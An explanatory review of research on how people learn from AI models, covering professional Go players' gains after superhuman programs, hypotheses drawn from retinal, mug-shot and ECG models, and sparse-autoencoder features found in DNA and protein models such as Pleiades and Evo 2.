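*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The researchers graded each move with KataGo, a free superhuman program. KataGo estimated the probability of winning after the human's move and after the move it would have made. If these were 51% and 54%, for example, the human's move was three percentage points worse. The smaller this gap, the higher the move scored on the researchers' Decision Quality Index.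 KataGo simulated 58 billion game patterns for the grading, or about 10,000 per move.

The researchers' Novelty Index is based on the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. They counted a game as more novel if that move came earlier.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, but they leave open whether this caused the improvement.

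The grading has a weakness because KataGo resembles the programs that players studied with. A player who learned to play the moves it rates highly would score well even where those ratings were wrong. The results of games between humans are a more independent check.

### Which players gained, and when

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) focused on the period around February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available program stronger than any human. They used a later program, Leela Zero, to grade the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Players could not consult programs during these games, so any improvement had to come from what they had learned beforehand.

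Before the release, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards, this gap shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 30%. The improvement grew from roughly 0.2 points in the first full quarter to 1.3 points by the end of 2019. The number of serious errors, moves at least ten points worse than the program's best, fell by a third.

Two comparisons suggest that the superhuman programs were responsible for the improvement in professional play. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, brought no improvement. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, who had less exposure to the superhuman programs.

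Players below the median age of about 27 gained most. Their average win rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated rise was 2.4 percentage points. The rise is useful evidence that the better grades reflected better play, because the winner of a game doesn't depend on a program's evaluation.

Weaker professionals improved slightly more than the strongest, by up to 49% compared with 45%. Most of the gain came in the opening. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180.

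### Watching moves and studying the analysis

Players had been able to see AlphaGo's moves for 19 months before Leela Zero appeared in October 2017. Leela Zero was free, and for any position it showed several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves it predicted would follow. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used this gap to study which kind of information helped players. They graded 1.3 million moves played by 357 South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020.

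Professional players' decisions barely improved while they could see only AlphaGo's moves. Their decisions improved markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Decisions from a player's 51st move to the 140th were about as good as before AlphaGo.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months. Professionals who were serving formed a comparison group because they had little access to the programs. Their decisions did not improve as other professionals' did, so a general upward trend is unlikely to explain the improvement, although the conscripts also played fewer tournaments and probably practised less.

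Shin and colleagues (2021) conclude that players learned from the programs' "reasoning processes" rather than from their moves alone. That description is generous, because the programs show a winning probability and a likely continuation but not the reasons for them. Leela Zero also let players analyze any position, including their own mistakes, as often as they liked. This unlimited feedback may have contributed as much to the improvement as the kind of information the program provided. Some of the improvement may also be a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games.

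### Memory, principles or experiment

Professionals may have memorised the programs' openings, learned new general principles, or become more willing to experiment. These explanations are compatible but make different predictions.

If players learned mainly by memorising, they should have improved mostly in positions that recur from game to game, and the opening gains fit this well. So do changes in joseki, the standard sequences that players have long relied on in the corners of the board. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves of these sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence of the AI era had been almost unknown before 2017, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of each year's four most common sequences rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. A standard index of concentration rose tenfold, equivalent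 to going from about 200 equally popular sequences to about 20. Players also spent less time on these moves and more on later ones, as people do when they have prepared the opening before the game.

General principles should help in positions a player has never studied. Shin and colleagues (2023) tested the memorisation explanation in several ways, and report that decisions improved even when players chose a different move from KataGo's. This is evidence against simple copying, but players may also have memorised the program's second or third choice. The small gains later in the game are harder to explain if players learned general principles, since those should help there too, although middle-game positions may be too complex for the principles to make much difference.

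Willingness to experiment would explain why professionals played more novel moves, but not why those moves got better. Professionals had good reason to doubt tradition as soon as AlphaGo won, yet their decisions hardly improved until they could check their ideas with a program. Experimenting probably helped mainly when players could get that feedback.

The increase in novelty is consistent with the narrower choice of corner sequences. A sequence can be new compared with the past and still become standard within a year or two, and familiar corner sequences can combine into a whole-board position nobody has seen.

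The strongest players adopted the new sequences most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Players have to work out for themselves why a program's sequence is good and how to follow it up, and Choi and colleagues (2025) suggest that stronger players are better at this. Stronger players may also study more.

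Choi and colleagues (2023) could not obtain records of which positions each player studied with a program, and these are the most useful missing data. If players improved only in those positions, they probably memorised moves. Improvement in unfamiliar positions that call for the same idea would suggest that they had learned a principle. Researchers could also start games from unusual but balanced positions, where memorised openings are useless. They could isolate the effect of willingness to experiment by telling some players that a traditional sequence is doubtful without letting them consult a program about the alternatives.

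### What professionals can explain

In interviews that Choi and colleagues (2023) quote, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, says that players used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were mistakes, but that the programs made this discussion "almost meaningless". He now counts a move as an error if it lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 40%, and as a critical mistake if it lowers it from 80% to 20%. He can tell from these numbers which move was bad and by how much, but not what was wrong with it.

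Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo and often reproduce their moves. It also reports that even Shin's moves match AI's choices only just over 37% of the time. Many of his other moves may be nearly as good.

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, is less happy with this way of learning. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said in MIT Technology Review (quoted in a TalkChess discussion started by smatovic, 2026).

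Shin's three-game match against KataGo in July 2026 was an attempt to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). KataGo was still much stronger, so he needed a handicap. He lost the first game and won the next two (Kwon, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*). *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다* (Cheon, 2026) calls his win in the second game, where he had a two-stone advantage, the first official win by a professional against KataGo. Shin said he had not beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap (Kim, 2026, *신진서 "AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신"*). The match cannot confirm this, because nobody knows how the best players of 2015 would have done against KataGo with the same handicap.

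### When the answer key is wrong

A program can be far stronger than any human overall and still be wrong about particular positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that several superhuman programs badly misjudge some positions that people handle correctly. One of its authors, a Go expert, learned to exploit this weakness and beat various programs without a computer's help.

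KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this may have made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. An opponent trained to exploit it still won 56% of its games against a retrained version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move.

Such positions are probably rare in professional openings, so they do little to undermine the studies above. But a learner who relies on the program to judge moves cannot tell when one has come up, because the program displays its winning probability the same way whether the estimate is accurate or badly wrong. It could mark a player's correct move as an error, and a diligent student would then stop playing it. A second program may make the same mistake, because more than one program has this weakness.

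The change in training habits makes this harder to catch. In the old group reviews, players could challenge a judgement and ask for reasons. If they now all defer to similar programs, they may learn the same mistakes, and nobody will play the moves that could expose those mistakes. Players could guard against this by writing down their own judgement and reasons before looking at the program's. Where they still disagree, they could play the position out from both sides to test the program's estimate.

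## Hypotheses drawn from image models: retinal photographs and mug shots

A Go program shows people moves they can try, but a model that classifies images usually gives only a label and a probability, so people who want to learn from it must first work out what in the image affects its prediction. Two groups of researchers did this, one with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and the other with police mug shots. They generated images that differed in ways that changed a model's prediction. People described the differences in words, and the researchers then tested those descriptions on other images.

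### Male and female retinas

Ophthalmologists examine retinal photographs for disease, but they could not tell a patient's sex from them. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network that could, using about 1.8 million images. Its AUC was 0.97, which means that if it were shown one randomly chosen male eye and one randomly chosen female eye, it would rate the male eye as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A Japanese model that anyone can download classifies 92% of photographs correctly, according to AOP's *Public release of AI that predicts biological sex from fundus images* (2024).

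Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to find out what a network uses to identify a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Sex is a convenient test case because patient records supply the right answer, though doctors have little need to learn it from a photograph. The researchers trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. With so few examples, its AUC was only 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another. A copy trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

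They then made explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. To measure each part's effect, they worked backwards through the network from the answer. The maps highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and, to a lesser extent, the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. But a map shows only which areas matter, not which features of them the network uses. If it highlights the optic disc, the network could be using the disc's size, its brightness or the sharpness of its edge.

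The researchers also used a program to alter retinal photographs so that the network would rate them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and a more prominent optic disc. The disc faded in the "female" versions. The researchers suspected that vessels and discs stand out more in men, and turned this idea into 14 hypotheses they could test with measurements.

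They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then tested nine of them on another 400. Five remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, with a minus sign where it was opposite to the prediction.

| Predicted difference in men | First 100 images | Next 400 images | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions and end points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
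| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage in the lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |
| More vessel coverage overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
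| Smaller vessel-free area around the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |

The second test was worth doing because disc size had been one of the strongest results in the first set, and a team that stopped there would have taught doctors to look for it. Every difference also shrank in the second test, as usually happens when researchers pick the largest results from a small sample. The evidence for vessel length and for coverage near the temple is thin, because their corrected p-values (0.045 and 0.048) are just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 500 photographs also seem to have come from only 367 patients, but the tests treated each photograph as independent.

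### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues next tried to teach the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, a participant saw one male and one female eye side by side and tried to pick the male one. Participants completed 100 trials without feedback, trained for about 15 minutes, and then completed another 100. The training consisted of a short illustrated presentation of the features and 50 practice trials, with the right answer shown after each choice.

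The ophthalmologists' average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the other group's from 52.0% to 66.2%. Neither group had done significantly better than chance beforehand, and years of reading retinal photographs gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to telling the sex of day-old chicks, which professionals take years to master. Biederman and Shiffrar found that novices could match the professionals soon after someone pointed out a single feature to look for, so finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

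The retinal study had no comparison group, so the participants may have learned partly from the 50 practice answers. Feedback can teach people a visual category that nobody has described to them. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, it taught people to pick up an overall impression of abnormality in breast X-rays, but they needed about nine hours and 6,470 images and retained the skill poorly without further exposure. Fifty practice trials therefore probably could not account for the whole improvement in the retinal study. Nobody reported retesting the retinal study's participants weeks later.

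The size of the improvement is also a little surprising. Someone who counted vessel junctions and end points perfectly, and always chose the eye with more, would be right about 58% of the time if the test photographs resembled the second set. Using all five features would raise the figure to about 65% if they were independent, but four of them describe the blood vessels and must overlap a good deal, so the true figure is probably lower. People who scored 66% may therefore have noticed something that the presentation left out, or the test photographs may have shown larger differences. A second group could receive the same practice trials with a presentation of features that had failed the test, such as disc size. If that group improved as much, the practice would explain the improvement.

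In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari and colleagues studied eyes damaged by diabetes. Their networks predicted patients' sex from images of these eyes at least as well as earlier networks trained on similarly small sets of images. This may mean that the disease looks different in men and women, which would be more useful for doctors to know than the sex differences in healthy eyes.

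### Morphing mug shots

In the retinal study, the researchers themselves decided what the altered images showed, while Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan gave that job to other people. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how US judges decide, within a day or two of an arrest, whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision is supposed to depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

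A network trained on records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, predicts from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge will jail the defendant. It does not predict whether the defendant will commit a crime. The quarter of defendants it rated most likely to be jailed had a detention rate 20.4 percentage points higher than the quarter it rated least likely. By comparison, detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

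Much of this signal was unfamiliar. Age, gender, race, skin colour and four traits that psychologists had already studied in faces, such as trustworthiness, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess the judges' decisions from the photographs. The guessers did only modestly better than chance, and the network's predictions stayed informative after the researchers controlled for those guesses.

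Showing people real mug shots with high and low predictions would not have revealed much, because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways. Suppose a face had 100 features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and only one affected the judge. Two defendants who received different decisions would differ on that feature and, on average, on about 50 others, so someone comparing their faces would have about 50 wrong explanations to choose from.

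Morphing removes most of these extra differences. The researchers used a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. A program starts from one face, calculates which small change to the numbers would most increase the predicted chance of detention, makes that change, and repeats. Each step gives another plausible face, which blending the pixels of two photographs would not. The first and last faces are as alike as possible except for what affects the prediction.

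To avoid reading their own ideas into these pairs, Ludwig and Mullainathan hired online workers to interpret them. The workers guessed which face in each pair the network rated more likely to be jailed, and were paid for accuracy. With feedback, they improved from slightly better than chance to nearly 70%. The researchers then asked them to describe the difference, and over 30% named how well groomed the person looked, according to Bocconi University's report on a talk about the study. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

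The researchers then repeated the process with new pairs that did not differ in grooming. This time people consistently described a wider, puffier or heavier face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced". Defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced were more likely to be released. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of defendants ranked by grooming, and by 7 points when ranked by heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

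### What the names leave out

Grooming and heaviness explain far more of the network's predictions than any earlier variable except gender, but they still explain only part of them. The 5.5-point and 7-point differences are respectively about a quarter and a third of the 20.4-point difference for the network's full prediction. Adding them would overstate their share if the same defendants tend to score high on both. Ludwig and Mullainathan could keep producing new pairs that hold the named features constant, but later features may be too slight or complicated for people to agree on a name.

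The retinal features leave out more. A network's AUC is the probability that it would rank the male eye above the female eye in a random pair, so it can be compared with people's accuracy at choosing the male eye. The trained participants scored about 0.66, close to the network they learned from. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the network used. Even equal scores would not establish this, since people and the network could have relied on different features. Poplin's network scored 0.97, so people have yet to learn most of what a retina shows about sex. Measuring more features may help. Yamashita and colleagues combined many measurements chosen from clinical knowledge and classified 77.9% of images correctly, although they tested about 40 measurements without correcting for multiple comparisons.

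Sometimes researchers cannot describe what a network has learned to detect. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays must therefore show a source of pain that medicine does not recognise, but the researchers could not isolate it.

A name also has to come from words people already have, and Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure cannot produce a wholly new concept. It found a new connection between familiar ideas, that being well-groomed predicts whether a defendant is jailed. Researchers had the opposite problem with AlphaZero's chess concepts, which they could illustrate with positions but struggled to name.

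When a feature has a familiar name, people can combine it with other things they know. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's example, someone who learns that skin colour affects jailing can ask whether it also affects police stops, and whether that effect weakens at night, when officers cannot see skin colour as well. Nobody could arrive at these questions from only a list of the defendants the network predicts are likely to be jailed.

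### Maps and generated images can mislead

Researchers studying a map can overlook something important, such as the fovea. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot et al., 2021), the network classified 85.4% of healthy eyes correctly but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea. This suggests that the network used the fovea, although diseased eyes may also differ in other ways, such as the patient's age. Other studies have pointed to the macula, the region around the fovea. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the macula as a theme in their maps. One of their 14 hypotheses did concern vessel coverage in the macula. Their published figures show that this hypothesis passed the first test (p = 0.028), but it is missing from the second.

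Maps can also be unreliable. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* warns that small changes to an image may alter which areas a map highlights. It also found that several studies had not checked whether the highlighted areas contained meaningful damage to small blood vessels. Delavari and colleagues did not depend on the maps being accurate, because they used them only as a source of guesses. Their tests can show whether men's and women's eyes differ in the five ways they guessed, but not whether the network uses any of those differences. To check that, they would have to change one feature at a time and see whether the network's output changed.

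Altered images answer part of this objection because they show what changes along with the prediction. But they depend on the program that draws them, which may also change features that don't affect the prediction. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) presents a method for drawing how a patient's retina would look with or without a disease, partly to train clinicians. Experts could not tell its colour photographs from real ones, and confirmed that the images contained meaningful signs of disease. They could judge this because they already knew the signs, but nobody could do the same for a feature that only the model had found, and a realistic picture of it could still be wrong.

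### When a correlation is enough

A defendant who looks dishevelled in a mug shot may also behave differently in court, and judges may be responding to the behaviour rather than the grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that grooming and heavy-facedness merely stood in for substance abuse, mental health or socioeconomic status. They also asked volunteers to decide whom to jail from criminal records and mug shots, after randomly morphing the faces to look more or less groomed or heavy-faced. The volunteers jailed the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. Because the morphing was random, the altered appearance must have influenced them. Real judges might act differently, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the question of what causes judges' decisions to later work.

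A lawyer's advice to tidy up before a hearing helps the client only if grooming affects the judge, but a doctor can identify patients at risk using any sign that reliably accompanies the risk, whatever the cause. A team led by Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for such a sign of sudden cardiac death in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Implanted defibrillators can prevent many of these deaths, but doctors struggle to identify who needs one.

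Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes the team's 2026 study. The researchers trained and tested a network on more than 440,000 ECGs from Sweden, matched to death certificates. It flagged about 2.2% of patients as high-risk. The annual rate of sudden cardiac death in this group was 7%, compared with 4.6% among patients flagged by the standard test, an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. That test had missed more than 86% of the patients the network flagged. The network also worked on data from the United States and Taiwan.

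To learn what the network had found, the team built a second one that gradually changed a low-risk patient's ECG into a high-risk version. Miller and colleagues had morphed ECGs in 2019 but, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, did not derive hypotheses that people could understand. Most of the changes in Obermeyer's morphs were familiar to cardiologists. But a slight slurring of the signal in aVL, one of the standard ECG views of the heart, was new to the medical literature. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread scarring, which can disrupt electrical signals and might explain the slurring. Nobody has yet confirmed this with tissue samples.

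A cardiologist could in principle learn to spot the slurring, but Scientific American reports no experiment in which cardiologists tried, and no figure for how well the slurring alone predicts death. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved, said much more research was needed before doctors could use the findings to decide who gets a defibrillator. Obermeyer does not recommend basing that decision on the network's score either. "You don't have to believe the AI at all," he said, because doctors can respond to a high score by ordering further tests.

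## Biomarkers and genome features found inside biology models

People can compare two morphed faces and describe what changed, but hardly anyone can do this with two long strings of DNA letters. To learn from models of DNA and proteins, researchers therefore often study the models' activations instead. A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A popular tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

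### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations for one input. An encoder turns x into a list h, usually a longer one, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it. *PairSAE* (2026), which applies the method to a model of how proteins fit together, gives the common form:

h = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Training adjusts the numbers in E, D, b and c. The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to the activations. These directions resemble the concept vectors from AlphaZero, but the autoencoder finds thousands at once without comparing good and bad moves.

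Training minimises a loss with two parts. One version, which *Position* (2025) describes, can be written as:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers also usually fix the length of D's columns, since training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen the columns to compensate.

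In this invented example, x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1 and c is zero. The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Feature strengths | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

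The second and third rows both rebuild x perfectly, but the third has a lower loss because it uses one feature instead of two. The last row has the lowest possible loss, so the penalty makes the autoencoder set the feature's strength slightly too low. A variant called BatchTopK avoids the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features across each batch of inputs. Researchers used it for both DNA models discussed below.

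The features come without names. Researchers have to work out what each one means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

### A model that detects Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported what researchers from Goodfire and the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente had found inside Prima Mente's model Pleiades. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services and advertises the project as a customer story, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

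The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion parameters. Pleiades learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, which *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes as a proprietary dataset. Each token stands for either a DNA letter or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. The model first learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences.

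Some of this DNA came from fragments that dying cells release into the blood. In cells, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it up. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters) wrap around each spool and about 20 more lie beside it. Fragments in blood are therefore most often about 167 base pairs long.

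Prima Mente trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades's activations for more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people. About half had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The classifier used only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. It summarized the fragments in each region, then combined the summaries into one prediction per person.

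The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Probes trained on Pleiades's last layer accurately predicted both a fragment's methylation and its length. This did not show which of the two the classifier used, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. They estimated each feature's contribution to the diagnosis using gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

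Another piece of evidence is less clear. When the researchers compressed the activations to three dimensions, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. Because the curve bends differently near biologically important lengths, Goodfire suggests that Pleiades represents them with special precision. But Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 base pairs as a minimum in one passage of its report and a peak in another.

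### The simpler classifier

The researchers next tried to detect the disease from fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures for each of 354 regions, including the average length and the share of fragments too short to wrap a whole nucleosome. To reduce the effect of differences between laboratories, they ranked each person's regions on each measure and used the ranks instead of the original values.

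This gave them 2,478 candidates and only 81 people, so many candidates would have separated patients from controls by luck. The researchers resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples. They then made the diagnosis with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 11 values into a probability.

The researchers tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the original group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed the disease. For comparison, they applied the same selection procedure to two previously reported kinds of measurement, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from.

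| Measurements | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length scored highest of the three kinds of measurement, but its true AUC could be anywhere from slightly better than guessing to nearly perfect. The intervals also overlap too much for a sample of 25 people to show that length works better than methylation, or that adding the other measurements helps.

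The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier responds specifically to Alzheimer's. A classifier that failed on every new group would also score about 0.5, but the OPTIMA result makes that explanation less likely.

It is hard to judge how much of Pleiades's ability the simple version keeps. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that the full model had an "89% success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% with protein markers. These success rates cover two diseases and can't be compared with the simple version's AUC, which covers only one.

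### Was fragment length a new discovery?

Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection, but Goodfire wrote that nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a review from August 2025, does mention an earlier comparison that found notable differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people.

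More evidence has come from outside the two companies. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in fragmentation across a range of diseases, based on sequencing blood DNA from 1,576 people. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, the public record of a dataset, reports that fragmentation analysis detected Alzheimer's in a study of 645 people. Both describe a group of 231 people and another of about 570, so the two projects probably share participants and should not count as independent confirmations.

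But Alzheimer's may not change the typical length of DNA fragments. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, the median length was 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, which was not a significant difference. This is consistent with the 11-number classifier, which compares regions of the genome within each person. A doctor would therefore need to know more than "fragment length matters" to use the finding.

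### What the researchers extracted

Other people can check and reuse the simple classifier. A laboratory that knows the 11 measurements and their weights can apply it to new blood samples without access to Pleiades or its proprietary data. If it misdiagnoses someone, researchers can see which measurements were responsible.

The recipe does not explain why the measurements differ. Dying cells may release DNA differently in people with Alzheimer's, or the difference may come from something else about the patients or their samples. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability cannot distinguish a sign of disease from an artefact of data collection. Knowing the 11 measurements makes the cause easier to investigate. For example, researchers could split one person's blood sample, process the halves differently and see which measurements change. Goodfire's customer story, *How we identified a novel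 class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation.

The recipe also may not reflect how Pleiades uses fragment length. The autoencoder pointed the researchers to fragment length in general, but they chose the seven measures partly from cancer research and used the patients' diagnoses to select the 11 combinations of measure and region. Someone who knew the cancer studies could have built much the same classifier without seeing the model.

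Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model helped people decide what to test first. This claim is reasonable, and an experiment could measure how much the model helps. Specialists who had not seen the model's features would rank a list of possible biomarkers, and researchers would compare the specialists' top choices with the model's on several hundred new patients.

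### Features in Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life. Its sparse autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 possible features. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model represents several things biologists already knew about, including the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, the sites where proteins attach to control genes, and prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

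The developers found such features by looking for ones that were more active in DNA containing a known element. Evo 2 was trained without labels, so these features are good evidence that it learned some real biology from the sequences themselves. Features for the parts of human genes also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data.

The prophage feature may have revealed prophages that a standard program missed. It was active in places that the program had not marked as viral but that contained genes typical of prophages. The feature also responded to spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the developers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral DNA. But a scrambled spacer is no longer viral,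 so the feature must respond partly to the surrounding DNA, and "prophage" is only an approximate name for it.

The laboratory tests in the Evo 2 paper checked whether DNA generated with the model was open or tightly packed in the intended places, so they do not settle what such features mean. Changing a feature and observing the effect on the generated DNA would give more direct evidence of what the feature does. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* called its first attempts at this preliminary.

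*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (July 2026) used the same autoencoder to look for features linked to genomes of biosecurity interest. The researchers chose and displayed the features on the same data, and they warn that the results are only "candidate associations". A second dataset would help test these associations, as it did in the retinal study.

### Features in protein models

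A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in a protein. *InterPLM* (2024) expanded the 320 activations in each layer of a small model, ESM-2, into 10,420 features. Many more features than original neurons matched known biological concepts. Some groups of features captured fine distinctions, such as variations in the binding sites of kinases, a family of enzymes.

InterPLM also used features to suggest annotations missing from protein databases. If a feature is active on nearly every protein with a certain binding site, and also on a protein with no such site listed, the database may be incomplete. This hypothesis is only a computer prediction until someone tests it, but it is useful because biochemists know how to do that.

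### Unstable features and borrowed labels

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that their features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large autoencoder for a language model, only about 30% of the features reappeared in a second run, so an autoencoder's features are not a fixed list of the concepts a model has.

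This is less of a problem for the Alzheimer's work, because all nine important features pointed to the same property, fragment length, and the final classifier contains none of those features. A different run might have divided fragment length among other features and still led the researchers to it. For a claim that rests on one feature, such as the prophage feature, researchers should train several autoencoders and check that a similar feature appears each time.

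Labels are another weak point, because nobody can study tens of thousands of features by hand. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 protein features, all labelled by GPT-5. A label can sound convincing and still be too broad or wrong. The best check is to test whether someone given only the label can predict which new proteins will activate the feature.

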